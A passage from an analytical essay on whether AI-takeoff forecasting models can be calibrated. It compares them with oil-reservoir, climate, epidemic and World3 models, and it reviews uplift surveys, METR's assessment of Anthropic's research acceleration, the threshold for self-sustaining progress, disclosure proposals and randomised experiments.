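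Carter picked arbitrary parameter values, ran the simulator, treated the output as history and tried to recover the values by calibration, according to Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong*. The data contained no errors and the equations were exactly right. Even so, Tavassoli, Carter and King reported in 2004 that the run that best matched past production could have the wrong rock properties and forecast badly. In *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006) added that a small error in the equations could stop every calibrated model from forecasting usefully. They also found no way to tell in advance which well-fitted models would predict well.

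Much of this is due to the geometry. Layers of good and poor sand alternate, so as the fault slips, a good layer comes to face a poor one and then, with more slip, another good one. Very different throws can therefore let similar amounts of fluid cross the fault.

Having only three unknowns also made the search easier. The 159,661 runs are equivalent to trying about 54 values of each. Covering the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model equally densely would take about 10⁵⁷ runs. Wahab (2010), in *Construction of the Midge History Match Model*, worked with more unknowns, using a simplified version of a BP field model that had 18 compartments and 72 free parameters. Several sets of values again matched the past about equally well but gave different forecasts.

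Takeoff modellers could easily copy Carter's test. One person would generate a history from a simulation with chosen parameters, and another would calibrate the same simulation to that history without knowing the parameters. If the two simulations then predicted very different takeoffs, the mismatch would come from the calibration, because the data and the model would both be correct.

### Climate models with offsetting errors

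How much a climate model warms depends mainly on forcing and climate sensitivity. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols (small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet) and other influences. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) compared a wide range of models used to simulate the twentieth century and found that total human-caused forcing differed between them by a factor of two. Models with high sensitivity tended to have low forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose assumed forcing varied threefold.

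A one-line energy balance is enough to see how the two errors cancel:

ΔT = F / (a + k)

F is the total forcing, a is the extra heat the planet radiates to space per degree of warming, and k is the heat the oceans absorb per degree. Sensitivity is about 3.7/a. The temperature record gives ΔT, but a small F with a small a can produce the same warming as a large F with a large a. The table uses round numbers, with k at 0.7 and past greenhouse forcing at 2.9.

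| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual warming from doubled CO₂ | 2 °C | 4.5 °C |
| Assumed aerosol forcing | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Total forcing | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Past warming | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 5 and aerosols disappear | 2.0 °C | 3.3 °C |

Estimates of r, the returns to AI research, have the same weakness. Research effort corresponds to forcing and r to sensitivity, which is why measuring effort by paper counts gives a very different r from measuring it by OpenAI's growth, even for the same algorithmic progress.

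Climate scientists suspected that some groups had, perhaps unintentionally, chosen aerosol values that made their model match the record. If so, the match was partly a result of that choice. This didn't undermine every conclusion drawn from the models. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, explained that studies looking for human influence rescale each simulated pattern of warming to fit the observations. An error in the overall size of a forcing or a response should therefore not affect whether these studies detect human influence, provided the pattern in space and time is right.

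The panel's likely range for sensitivity narrowed from 2–4.5 °C in 2007 to 2.5–4 °C in 2021, though not mainly through closer fits to the same temperature curve. An important 2020 assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined the record of recent warming with studies of clouds and other feedbacks and with evidence from cold and warm climates in the distant past. The recent record helped to rule out low values, but it was weak evidence against high ones, partly because aerosols could still have hidden some of the warming. Crook and Forster (2011) had pointed out in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback* that confidence in a forecast requires realistic sensitivity and ocean heat storage as well as a realistic temperature curve.

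### Epidemic curves before the peak

Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and imposed a strict lockdown three days later. By the end of the month, the growth of COVID-19 cases was slowing. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a simple model to the daily number of active cases from 1 to 29 March. The model fitted the data well, but cases ever peaked as a result of the lockdown in only 26 per cent of the fitted parameter sets. In the rest, cases kept growing exponentially, at a slower rate.

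In the model, people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it, for essential work or because they ignore the rules, at a rate p. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate b and recover or die at a rate m. The lockdown stops the epidemic only if

(b/m) × p/(p + q) < 1

With typical fitted values of 0.425 for b, 0.021 for m, 0.062 for q and 0.007 for p, the left-hand side is 2.05, so cases keep growing. If p were 0.003, the left-hand side would be 0.93 and cases would peak about 87 days after the schools closed. The two curves differ by only 6 per cent on 29 March, the last day of data, but twofold after 60 days and eightfold after 120. Both curves bend, so Castro and colleagues warn against reading a bend as a sign that the epidemic is under control.

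Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March and the forecast had assumed the earlier measures, so the later peak doesn't refute the 26 per cent. Medium-term forecasts made after the peak were not much better. With data up to 9 May, the forecast of when active cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months.

Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on simulated data with no noise or gaps, generated with parameter values under which the lockdown fails. The lockdown still succeeded under 3 per cent of the fitted parameter sets. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast either.

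Some popular alternatives gave more definite answers only because of their shape. Logistic and Gompertz curves always level off, so an analyst who fits one to an epidemic has assumed, before looking at the data, that it will end. An analyst who chooses an exponential or accelerating curve for AI time horizons similarly assumes much of the answer in advance.

Castro and colleagues found that forecasts for Spanish regions varied most where the epidemic was closest to the boundary between control and growth. Takeoff models have a similar threshold at r = 1, and many estimates of r are close to it. A small error there changes what kind of future a model predicts, as well as when it arrives.

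### Four futures for the world economy

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a simulation called World3 to trace population, industry, food, resources and pollution to 2100. Its scenarios illustrated how the system might behave and were not point predictions. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from the model's 2004 revision with data on ten variables. A scenario counted as a closest fit for a variable if it matched the data better than the others, its latest value was within 20 per cent of the data, its latest rate of change was within 50 per cent, and its average error since about 1990 was under 20 per cent. If scenarios tied, each counted as a closest fit.

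| Scenario | Assumptions | Closest fits | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | 4 | Collapse as resources run out |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the natural resources | 6 | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | The same, with exceptionally fast technological progress | 7 | Decline without collapse |
| Stabilised world | The same, with new social priorities | 3 | Population and welfare level off |

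No scenario passed for two of the variables. The counts are close because the scenarios barely diverge before 2020. The two leading scenarios are especially hard to tell apart, though only one ends in collapse. Some results also depended on a single cut-off. For human welfare, the technology scenario was the closest fit because its rate of change was off by 40 per cent, while two others that matched the level about as well were off by 62 and 67 per cent. Herrington notes that another year of data could reverse this result.

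A different scoring method reversed the ranking of the two business-as-usual scenarios. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) gave more weight to the variables with better data and found an overall error of 0.332 for the first scenario and 0.347 for the second. They then adjusted up to 35 parameters to fit about 50 years of data, which cut the error to 0.272 but made the model less plausible. The best fit has 102 per cent of the working-age population in the labour force, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 to 116 years, which moves the peak in pollution about half a century into the future.

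When Nebel and colleagues started the search from different values, they found different parameter sets with similar errors. All of these sets still led to collapse, which the researchers count as a sign of robustness. This is somewhat reassuring about the parameters, but every run used the same feedback loops, so we can't conclude from the agreement that the loops are right.

Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) ran a newer calibration in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, fitting 54 constants at once to 22 data series. They could not identify the effect of pollution on death rates, because pollution in the model raises mortality only above a threshold, which it never reached in the historical period. The parameter helps determine whether the model predicts a collapse, but had no effect on its results for the historical period. Similarly, the research taste of AI systems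 beyond the human range affects takeoff forecasts but has had no effect on the historical data.

### Keeping every fit

The hydrologist Keith Beven has long argued that modellers should stop looking for the single best set of parameter values. In 1992, Beven and Andrew Binley proposed an alternative, generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation. The modeller draws many parameter sets from wide ranges, runs the model with each, and scores every run against the observations. The modeller then discards the runs that score below a chosen cut-off and keeps the rest. The forecast is the whole spread of the remaining runs' predictions, weighted by score.

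This method would keep all three pairs of λ and β that have the same ratio. The forecast speed-up from a hundredfold increase in research effort would then range from 4 to 250 times, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be very useful. Critics also object that the modeller's choice of cut-off affects the width of the forecast.

The method can include models with different structures as well as different parameter values. *Combined Uncertainty and History-Matching Study of a Deepwater Turbidite Reservoir*, in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, describes a team that began with several geological interpretations of one field. An equivalent takeoff study would run the standard discovery equation alongside Trammell's model of parallel research and a version with Ord's minimum generation time.

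Erdil and colleagues, and later Ho and Whitfill, did part of this when they weighted parameter sets of the discovery equation by their fit to past progress. The full simulations of AI takeoff, however, take their parameters mainly from judgement. Nobody appears to have scored complete runs against several years of data on compute, staff, efficiency and capability together and discarded the runs that fit poorly.

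### Profiling the forecast

A profile likelihood and an ordinary sensitivity analysis both vary one parameter at a time, but only the profile likelihood refits the others. Tavassoli and colleagues did a sensitivity analysis on their invented oil field, holding two unknowns fixed while varying the third.

The difference is large when parameters can compensate for each other. In the middle pair from the earlier example, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.49. If β stays fixed and λ rises to 1.2, the growth of algorithmic efficiency no longer holds steady and the fit immediately gets worse, so λ looks well determined. If β can move too, it rises to 0.98 and the fit is as good as before, so the profile is flat.

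Statisticians can also profile a forecast directly. They fix the prediction, for instance a gap of two years between an automated coder and superintelligence, and find the parameter values that best fit the past while producing that gap. Then they repeat the search for one year, five years and so on. If the best fits are all about equally good, the data don't constrain the forecast, even if a simulation produces a narrow interval. This method would have suited the Spanish epidemic, where some good fits had cases peaking and others had them never peaking.

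A takeoff modeller would need an explicit rule for calculating how probable the observed data are under each run, and the rule would have to account for errors in estimates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Most full simulations lack such a rule. The refitting should be quick, since Costa-Alves and colleagues calibrated all 54 World3 constants in under ten minutes on one processor core, after rewriting the model so that a computer could calculate how each constant affects the model's fit. Published work on takeoff includes many sensitivity analyses, but apparently no profile of a forecast from a full simulation.

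### Withholding later data

The team with several geological models fitted them to part of the production record and tested their predictions on the rest. This is the most familiar remedy, and it guards against fitting noise. But withheld data can separate models only if the models' predictions for that data differ. In the World3 comparison, four scenarios with different endings could all have passed a test on data from before 2020, because they had not yet diverged.

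Erdil and colleagues have used this remedy on Stockfish, but only for progress made while humans did the research. Kwa doubted that a similar test of a takeoff model was feasible. The AI Futures Project's forecast revisions are a looser test, because the forecasters changed their assumptions as well as the data.

A stricter test has recently become possible, because METR has estimated the speed-up in progress at Anthropic after October 2025. A modeller could calibrate a simulation to data from before that date and check whether it produces the same speed-up. But anyone who already knows what happened would find it hard to keep that knowledge from influencing the parameters. Publishing predictions for the next year avoids that problem, and works best for quantities where competing parameter sets soon give different predictions.

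### Allowing for error in the model

All three of those remedies can fail if the equations are wrong. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016) warns that fitting an inaccurate model to a large amount of field data can make engineers underestimate the uncertainty of a forecast. More data narrow the range of parameter values around ones that compensate for the model's faults.

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan demonstrated this in 2014 with a very simple machine. The model assumes that the work it delivers is proportional to effort, θ times x. The real machine loses some work to friction:

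work = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

The machine's true efficiency without friction, θ, is 0.65. Fitting the straight line to exact data for efforts between 0 and 4 gives about 0.57. The line is never off by more than 0.1 in that range, and extra data only make the analyst more confident in the wrong value.

Their remedy is to add a term for the model's own error:

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

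Here δ(x), the model discrepancy, is an unknown function that the analyst estimates together with θ. This widens the interval for θ so that it can include the true value. But a vague δ can absorb almost any mismatch, so the data no longer constrain θ much. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan got a good estimate only when they added what they knew about the error, such as that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases.

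Extrapolation remains difficult even with the correct θ. At an effort of 20, the real machine delivers 6.5 units of work, while the fitted line predicts 11.3 and a line with the correct θ predicts 13. Accurate extrapolation would also require knowing how the model's error grows outside the range of the data.

For a takeoff model, this means stating how wrong the discovery equation might be when research effort jumps a hundredfold, and in which direction. Trammell's limits on parallel work and the minimum length of a training run suggest that the equation overstates the speed-up because it leaves them out, much as the straight line leaves out friction. A modeller could turn those arguments into a prior for δ. Forecasters have made such allowances informally, as Lifland did for *AI 2027*, but no takeoff model yet seems to include a formal discrepancy term. The random term in Erdil and colleagues'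 equation represents luck in research, not a persistent error.

### Where the comparison fails

The four fields differ in how much evidence modellers have beyond the curve they are fitting. Climate modellers can draw on physics that scientists can test in a laboratory or measure from satellites, and on evidence from past climates. Petroleum engineers can take rock samples and drill another well. Epidemics recur, so an epidemiologist in Madrid could use the time between infections measured in Wuhan or Lombardy, although Castro and colleagues caution that a directly measured value may not be right for a simplified model.

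World3 is the closest parallel to a takeoff model because its modellers have no second world to learn from. It also resembles a takeoff model in that its equations describe social and economic behaviour and many of its variables, such as pollution, have no agreed measure. Nebel and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from its curves after the turning points, because people would reorganise the economy during a collapse while the model's relationships stay fixed. Companies would surely reorganise research during a takeoff as well.

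Takeoff modellers have one advantage over modellers of world growth, because they can use experiments. An AI company can give one team of AI agents ten times the compute of another and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun the world economy with half the resources. Such experiments could supply values for λ or for the substitution between compute and researchers, as laboratory measurements do for climate models. They would be less informative about systems that don't exist yet. A modeller can take a λ from chess engines and a rate of improvement from other AI skills, but there has been no earlier takeoff to show whether either still applies once AI systems are better at research than the people who built them.

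## Evidence from uplift measurements, company data and experiments

The inputs to AI research have mostly grown together and at steady rates, so trends can't separate their effects, but other data can. If a company's spending on AI labour suddenly grows much faster than its staff, researchers can learn things from how progress responds that they couldn't learn from a steady trend. Someone with access to the company can also measure a single link in the feedback loop, such as how much more research the staff do with a better model. The company can give randomly chosen teams more compute or more AI agents and compare their results with those of other teams. Cunningham and colleagues have worked out which of these measurements a forecast needs and made a first calibration with the few figures available.

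### The 15 per cent threshold

Their model covers research that AI has only partly automated. With staff and compute held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

r × u × k > 1

Here r is the returns to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and k is the number of points that a unit increase in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency adds. The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. (Formally, u and k are elasticities, with capability defined as the exponential of the index.)

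A regression of the index on the logarithm of training compute gives a k of about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They set r at 1 because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year. The condition is then u > 1/6.5, which means that each index point must increase research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

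Algorithmic efficiency tripled in a year, which added about seven points of AI capability. Research effort also tripled over that year, so each point gained from better algorithms came with about 15 per cent more effort. Until now companies have increased effort by hiring people and buying chips. Without more hiring or chips, progress can keep its pace only if each new point of AI capability raises research effort by 15 per cent, and it accelerates if each point raises effort by more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so on this calibration Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research effort by 15 per cent.

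Cunningham and colleagues compare the threshold with a rough estimate of recent gains. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over the 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a twelvefold uplift over those points.

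### How much the threshold moves

The gap between 9 and 15 per cent looks comfortable, but it depends on an r of 1, which comes from the lowest of the main estimates of algorithmic progress. Here are the thresholds for the other estimates, if research effort still triples each year:

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | r | Effort needed per point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
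| 3-fold a year | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 6-fold a year | 1.6 | 9% | 4.5-fold |
| 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

With sixfold growth the reported uplift is just short of the threshold, and with tenfold growth it is past it.

The middle row, however, combines estimates based on different slopes. The sixfold estimate uses the flatter slope within model families, while the k of 6.5 uses the steeper slope across all models. Reducing k by a quarter, to about 5, to match the flatter slope raises the threshold from 9 to 12 per cent. Using the steeper slope throughout gives growth of 2.7-fold a year and a threshold of 17 per cent. An analyst who changes r without checking k can therefore count the same gain twice, once as a strong effect of efficiency on capability and again as fast growth in efficiency.

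Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out because they think its share of spending is still low. But if it averaged 5 per cent of research spending, its growth would raise the growth of total effort from threefold to nearly fivefold a year. The threshold would then be 22 per cent if efficiency grew threefold, or 10 per cent if it grew tenfold.

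The 9 per cent is an average over about a year and a half, but the condition concerns the gain at the latest point. If uplift was only 1.2 halfway through the 16 points and then rose to 4, it grew by an average of 15 per cent a point in the second half. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The fourfold uplift is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, and they consider it very likely too high.

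### What uplift studies have measured

The oldest and best-designed evidence is a randomised controlled trial by METR (2025), in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own repositories. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The result describes AI from early 2025 in one setting, where the developers already knew the code well. A more lasting finding is that people can be wrong about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down.

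This matters because nearly all the later figures are self-reports. In METR's 2026 survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) criticized in detail an earlier Anthropic survey, reported in the company's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions at all.

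Companies also report what their staff and AI systems produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

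The last two figures would imply very different uplifts in Kwa's simple model. There, an AI that does a share f of the work multiplies human labour by 1/(1 − f), which gives 1.35 for 26 per cent and 5 for 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is a share of code, so a modeller can infer little from it about how researchers divide their time between coding and other work. The 26 per cent figure is closer to f, but it leaves out all the work that AI does under closer supervision.

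### From faster tasks to more research

Kwa (2026) tried to convert the eightfold increase in code into an uplift for researchers. If each line is as useful as before, every model Kwa considered gives an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

Suppose, for example, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could only double the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much useful code, they must therefore have found ways to replace other work with code, perhaps by running many experiments instead of thinking hard about one. If the two kinds of work combine in Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher.

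The assumption about usefulness is the weak point. If half the extra code is padding, so that the amount of useful code rises only fourfold, the uplift falls to 2. One reader of Kwa's note objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones more often, in which case much of the extra code has little value.

Research effort also depends on compute for experiments, so an uplift for researchers raises total effort by a smaller factor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has the same weight in a Cobb-Douglas model of research effort, a fourfold uplift for staff multiplies effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and the gain per point falls from 9 per cent to 3 per cent. The factor of 2.8 from the code example becomes 1.4. If staff and compute are harder to substitute for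 each other than in that model, the increase is even smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues also derive the gain per point from budgets, which avoids surveys. If companies divide their money efficiently, then

u = γ × S

where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers, and γ is how many more of those systems one point of capability is worth, in proportional terms. Estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running the existing one for longer put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. With γ at 0.3, a company would reach the 15 per cent threshold when it spent half its research budget on AI labour. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would barely be enough. At an r of 2.1 the required shares drop to about a quarter and a half.

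No company publishes S. The estimate of γ is dated and combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. But S is a budget share, which is easier to audit than an employee's impression of working faster, and a sharp rise in it would be a warning that the threshold was getting closer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure directly whether progress has sped up, without estimating the separate links. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with access that outsiders had not had before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

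The estimate that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since that month, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models contribute to this result. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump rather than part of a lasting change in pace.

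Different analysis choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

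Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. A modeller needs these to calculate r and the weight on compute.

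In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Whether the figure is just below or just above two doesn't matter for a takeoff model, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a factor of two, provided AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had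 already crossed it.

### Does the speed-up match the uplift?

The two kinds of evidence should agree, but comparing them requires converting capability growth into algorithmic progress. Capability grows with both algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Suppose that before the break efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year and training compute at 1.5, for a total of 2.6. If the total then rose 1.9-fold, to 4.9, while compute kept growing at 1.5, efficiency must have grown at 3.4, about three times its old rate. If Anthropic's training compute hardly grew in either period, the growth rate of efficiency rose only 1.9-fold. A doubling in the pace of capability growth therefore means that algorithmic progress sped up two- to threefold.

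If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, this range falls to between 1.7 and 2.7. AI must then have multiplied research effort by at least that factor, unless doubling effort more than doubles discovery. But even the fourfold uplift in the staff survey, which is probably exaggerated, translated into only 1.6 times the effort. A twofold uplift would give 1.3 times.

The two can't both be right under these assumptions. Researchers' work may matter more than their share of the budget suggests, for example because better-designed experiments save compute. Benchmark scores may also have improved faster than the underlying algorithms, or AI may account for less of the progress.

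The blogger nostalgebraist makes a case for the last of these in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. Progress at the industry's frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but the acceleration was at OpenAI, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic had no comparable acceleration until late 2025. If AI coding agents were the cause, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, because it uses them too, yet each company has accelerated only once. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration was the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, about a year later.

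Epoch AI has some evidence for this explanation. Three of its four capability measures sped up, and two straight lines fit these best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models. METR's finding about training compute doesn't exclude the explanation, since a company can move compute from one kind of training to another without increasing the total. But METR saw separate compute figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI, so it may have evidence against this explanation that it can't publish. The comparison between companies is a good test in principle, and it will become stronger if OpenAI's record shows a second break, or continues without one while the company's use of agents grows.

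### Calculating r after a break

Forecasters would normally be glad of a break in a trend, because the delay and size of the response to a change in effort can separate λ from β. It also means that they can no longer calculate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. The full relationship is

d ln g_A / dt = λ g_R − β g_A

and the shortcut assumes that the left-hand side is zero. If the growth rate of efficiency doubles in a year, the left-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69, and rearranging gives

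r = g_A / g_R + 0.69 / (β g_R)

Suppose efficiency and effort both grew at an average rate of 1.6 over that year. The shortcut gives an r of 1, but the correct value is 1.4 if β is 0.98, 1.9 if β is 0.49 and 2.8 if β is 0.245. The shortcut therefore underestimates r whenever progress is accelerating, and the size of the error depends on β, which the steady trend could not determine. An analyst who combines the new, faster growth of efficiency with an old figure for effort can easily get an r that is too high. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the formula may fail once AI is driving progress, and list measuring r away from balanced growth as future work.

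Data from both sides of the break give two equations for the two unknowns. Suppose efficiency and effort each grew at 1.1 beforehand, so that λ equals β. During the year of acceleration, λ × (g_R − 1.6) = 0.69. If effort grew at 2.0 that year, λ is 1.7. If it grew at 2.5, λ is 0.8, and if it grew at 3.5, λ is 0.4. A single break is therefore enough to identify λ if we know how fast research effort grew during it, which requires knowing how much AI labour the company used and how much that labour was worth. The calculation would also be badly wrong if nostalgebraist is right, because it would attribute the effect of a change in training methods to extra effort.

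A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the loop has passed the threshold. The three-term condition concerns whether progress would keep accelerating with staff and compute fixed, but AI companies have been adding both, along with far more compute for running agents. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but one measurement of the pace can't show whether it does.

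The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI helps with only some of the algorithms that developers need. If the low-level code that runs on chips already achieves half of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Optimisation of this kind is easy to check, so it probably speeds up first. Progress then slows again unless AI also improves the parts that are harder to check.

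### What companies could disclose

Much of the missing information consists of ordinary business records. The table lists some of the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish.

| Figure | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | The growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so r |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI labour, by year | The growth of research effort, the weight on compute, and the budget-based estimate of u |
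| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | The growth of research effort, by a second route |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | Whether better algorithms and more compute raise capability equally |
| The share of technical advances that AI produces | How strongly research effort responds to capability |

The first row probably deserves priority, since Tadepalli found that uncertainty about efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. A list of compute totals would also reveal less about a company's methods than most of the other rows. The price index is hard to construct because compute gets cheaper every year while wages don't, and no existing index combines the two.

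Companies have reasons to keep such figures from competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. Each company now chooses which statistics to release, so nobody can compare Anthropic's share of autonomous work with OpenAI's growth in coding compute.

### Randomised experiments

Disclosure alone can't solve the problem of inputs that move together for a common reason. For example, a company that expects a breakthrough may hire more people and buy more chips at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much the researchers improve the software.

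Suppose teams with ten times the compute make 2.5 times as much progress in a month. The elasticity of progress to compute is then log 2.5 / log 10, or about 0.4, which is λ multiplied by the weight on compute. Varying the number of researchers gives λ multiplied by the weight on labour, and the two elasticities sum to λ. Teams that receive more of both show whether the inputs substitute for each other. A month is too short to measure β.

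The number of teams needed depends on how much luck affects research results. If the results of identical teams typically differ by a factor of two, measuring that elasticity with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 18 teams in each group. Few companies would take 36 teams of human researchers off their normal work, let alone give half of them ten times the compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead, which is cheaper. The result would then apply to agents, which may duplicate each other's work more than people do because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. A measurement for agents is arguably more relevant to a takeoff forecast than one for people.

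The easiest method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. In principle, their answers determine λ, the weights and the elasticity of substitution, σ, but the answers expected under different values of σ are close together. With λ at 0.6 and two thirds of the weight on compute, doubling the researchers adds 15 per cent to progress if σ is 1 and 12 per cent if σ is 0.5. Managers probably could not tell these apart, given how badly developers judged the effect of AI on their own work. The gap is much wider for a hundredfold increase in researchers, which speeds progress up 2.5 times if σ is 1 and 1.3 times if σ is 0.5, but no manager has experience of such an increase.

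Scaling tests address a different uncertainty, raised by Ho and Whitfill, about how often an algorithm that works in a small training run also works in a large one. If small runs are a reliable guide, automated researchers can make progress without much compute, and the pessimistic version of the substitution estimate loses its main support. The same tests would also improve the estimate of the third term of the condition. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Gundlach and colleagues that put growth in pretraining efficiency at 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. With effort tripling, the threshold is 18 per cent a point using the frontier figure and 42 per cent using the small-scale one. Only a handful of companies can test an algorithm at frontier scale, because doing so takes a frontier training run.

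Ho and Whitfill also propose experiments that vary the training data and the algorithms separately, to find out how much of the measured progress comes from data. They don't expect any of this to settle the debate, partly because an experiment can precisely estimate a parameter of the wrong model.

The most direct way to measure the middle term would be for a company to randomly assign its staff an older or a newer model for each research task and compare how long the tasks take. Nobody seems to have run this trial, though Cunningham and colleagues ask for something close to it. If the models are one index point apart and task times vary by a factor of two, reliably detecting a 15 per cent difference would require nearly 400 tasks in each group. But if staff account for only a third of research effort, that one point has to make them more than 50 per cent faster for the loop to sustain itself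 at an r of 1. About 45 tasks in each group would be enough to detect a difference that large.
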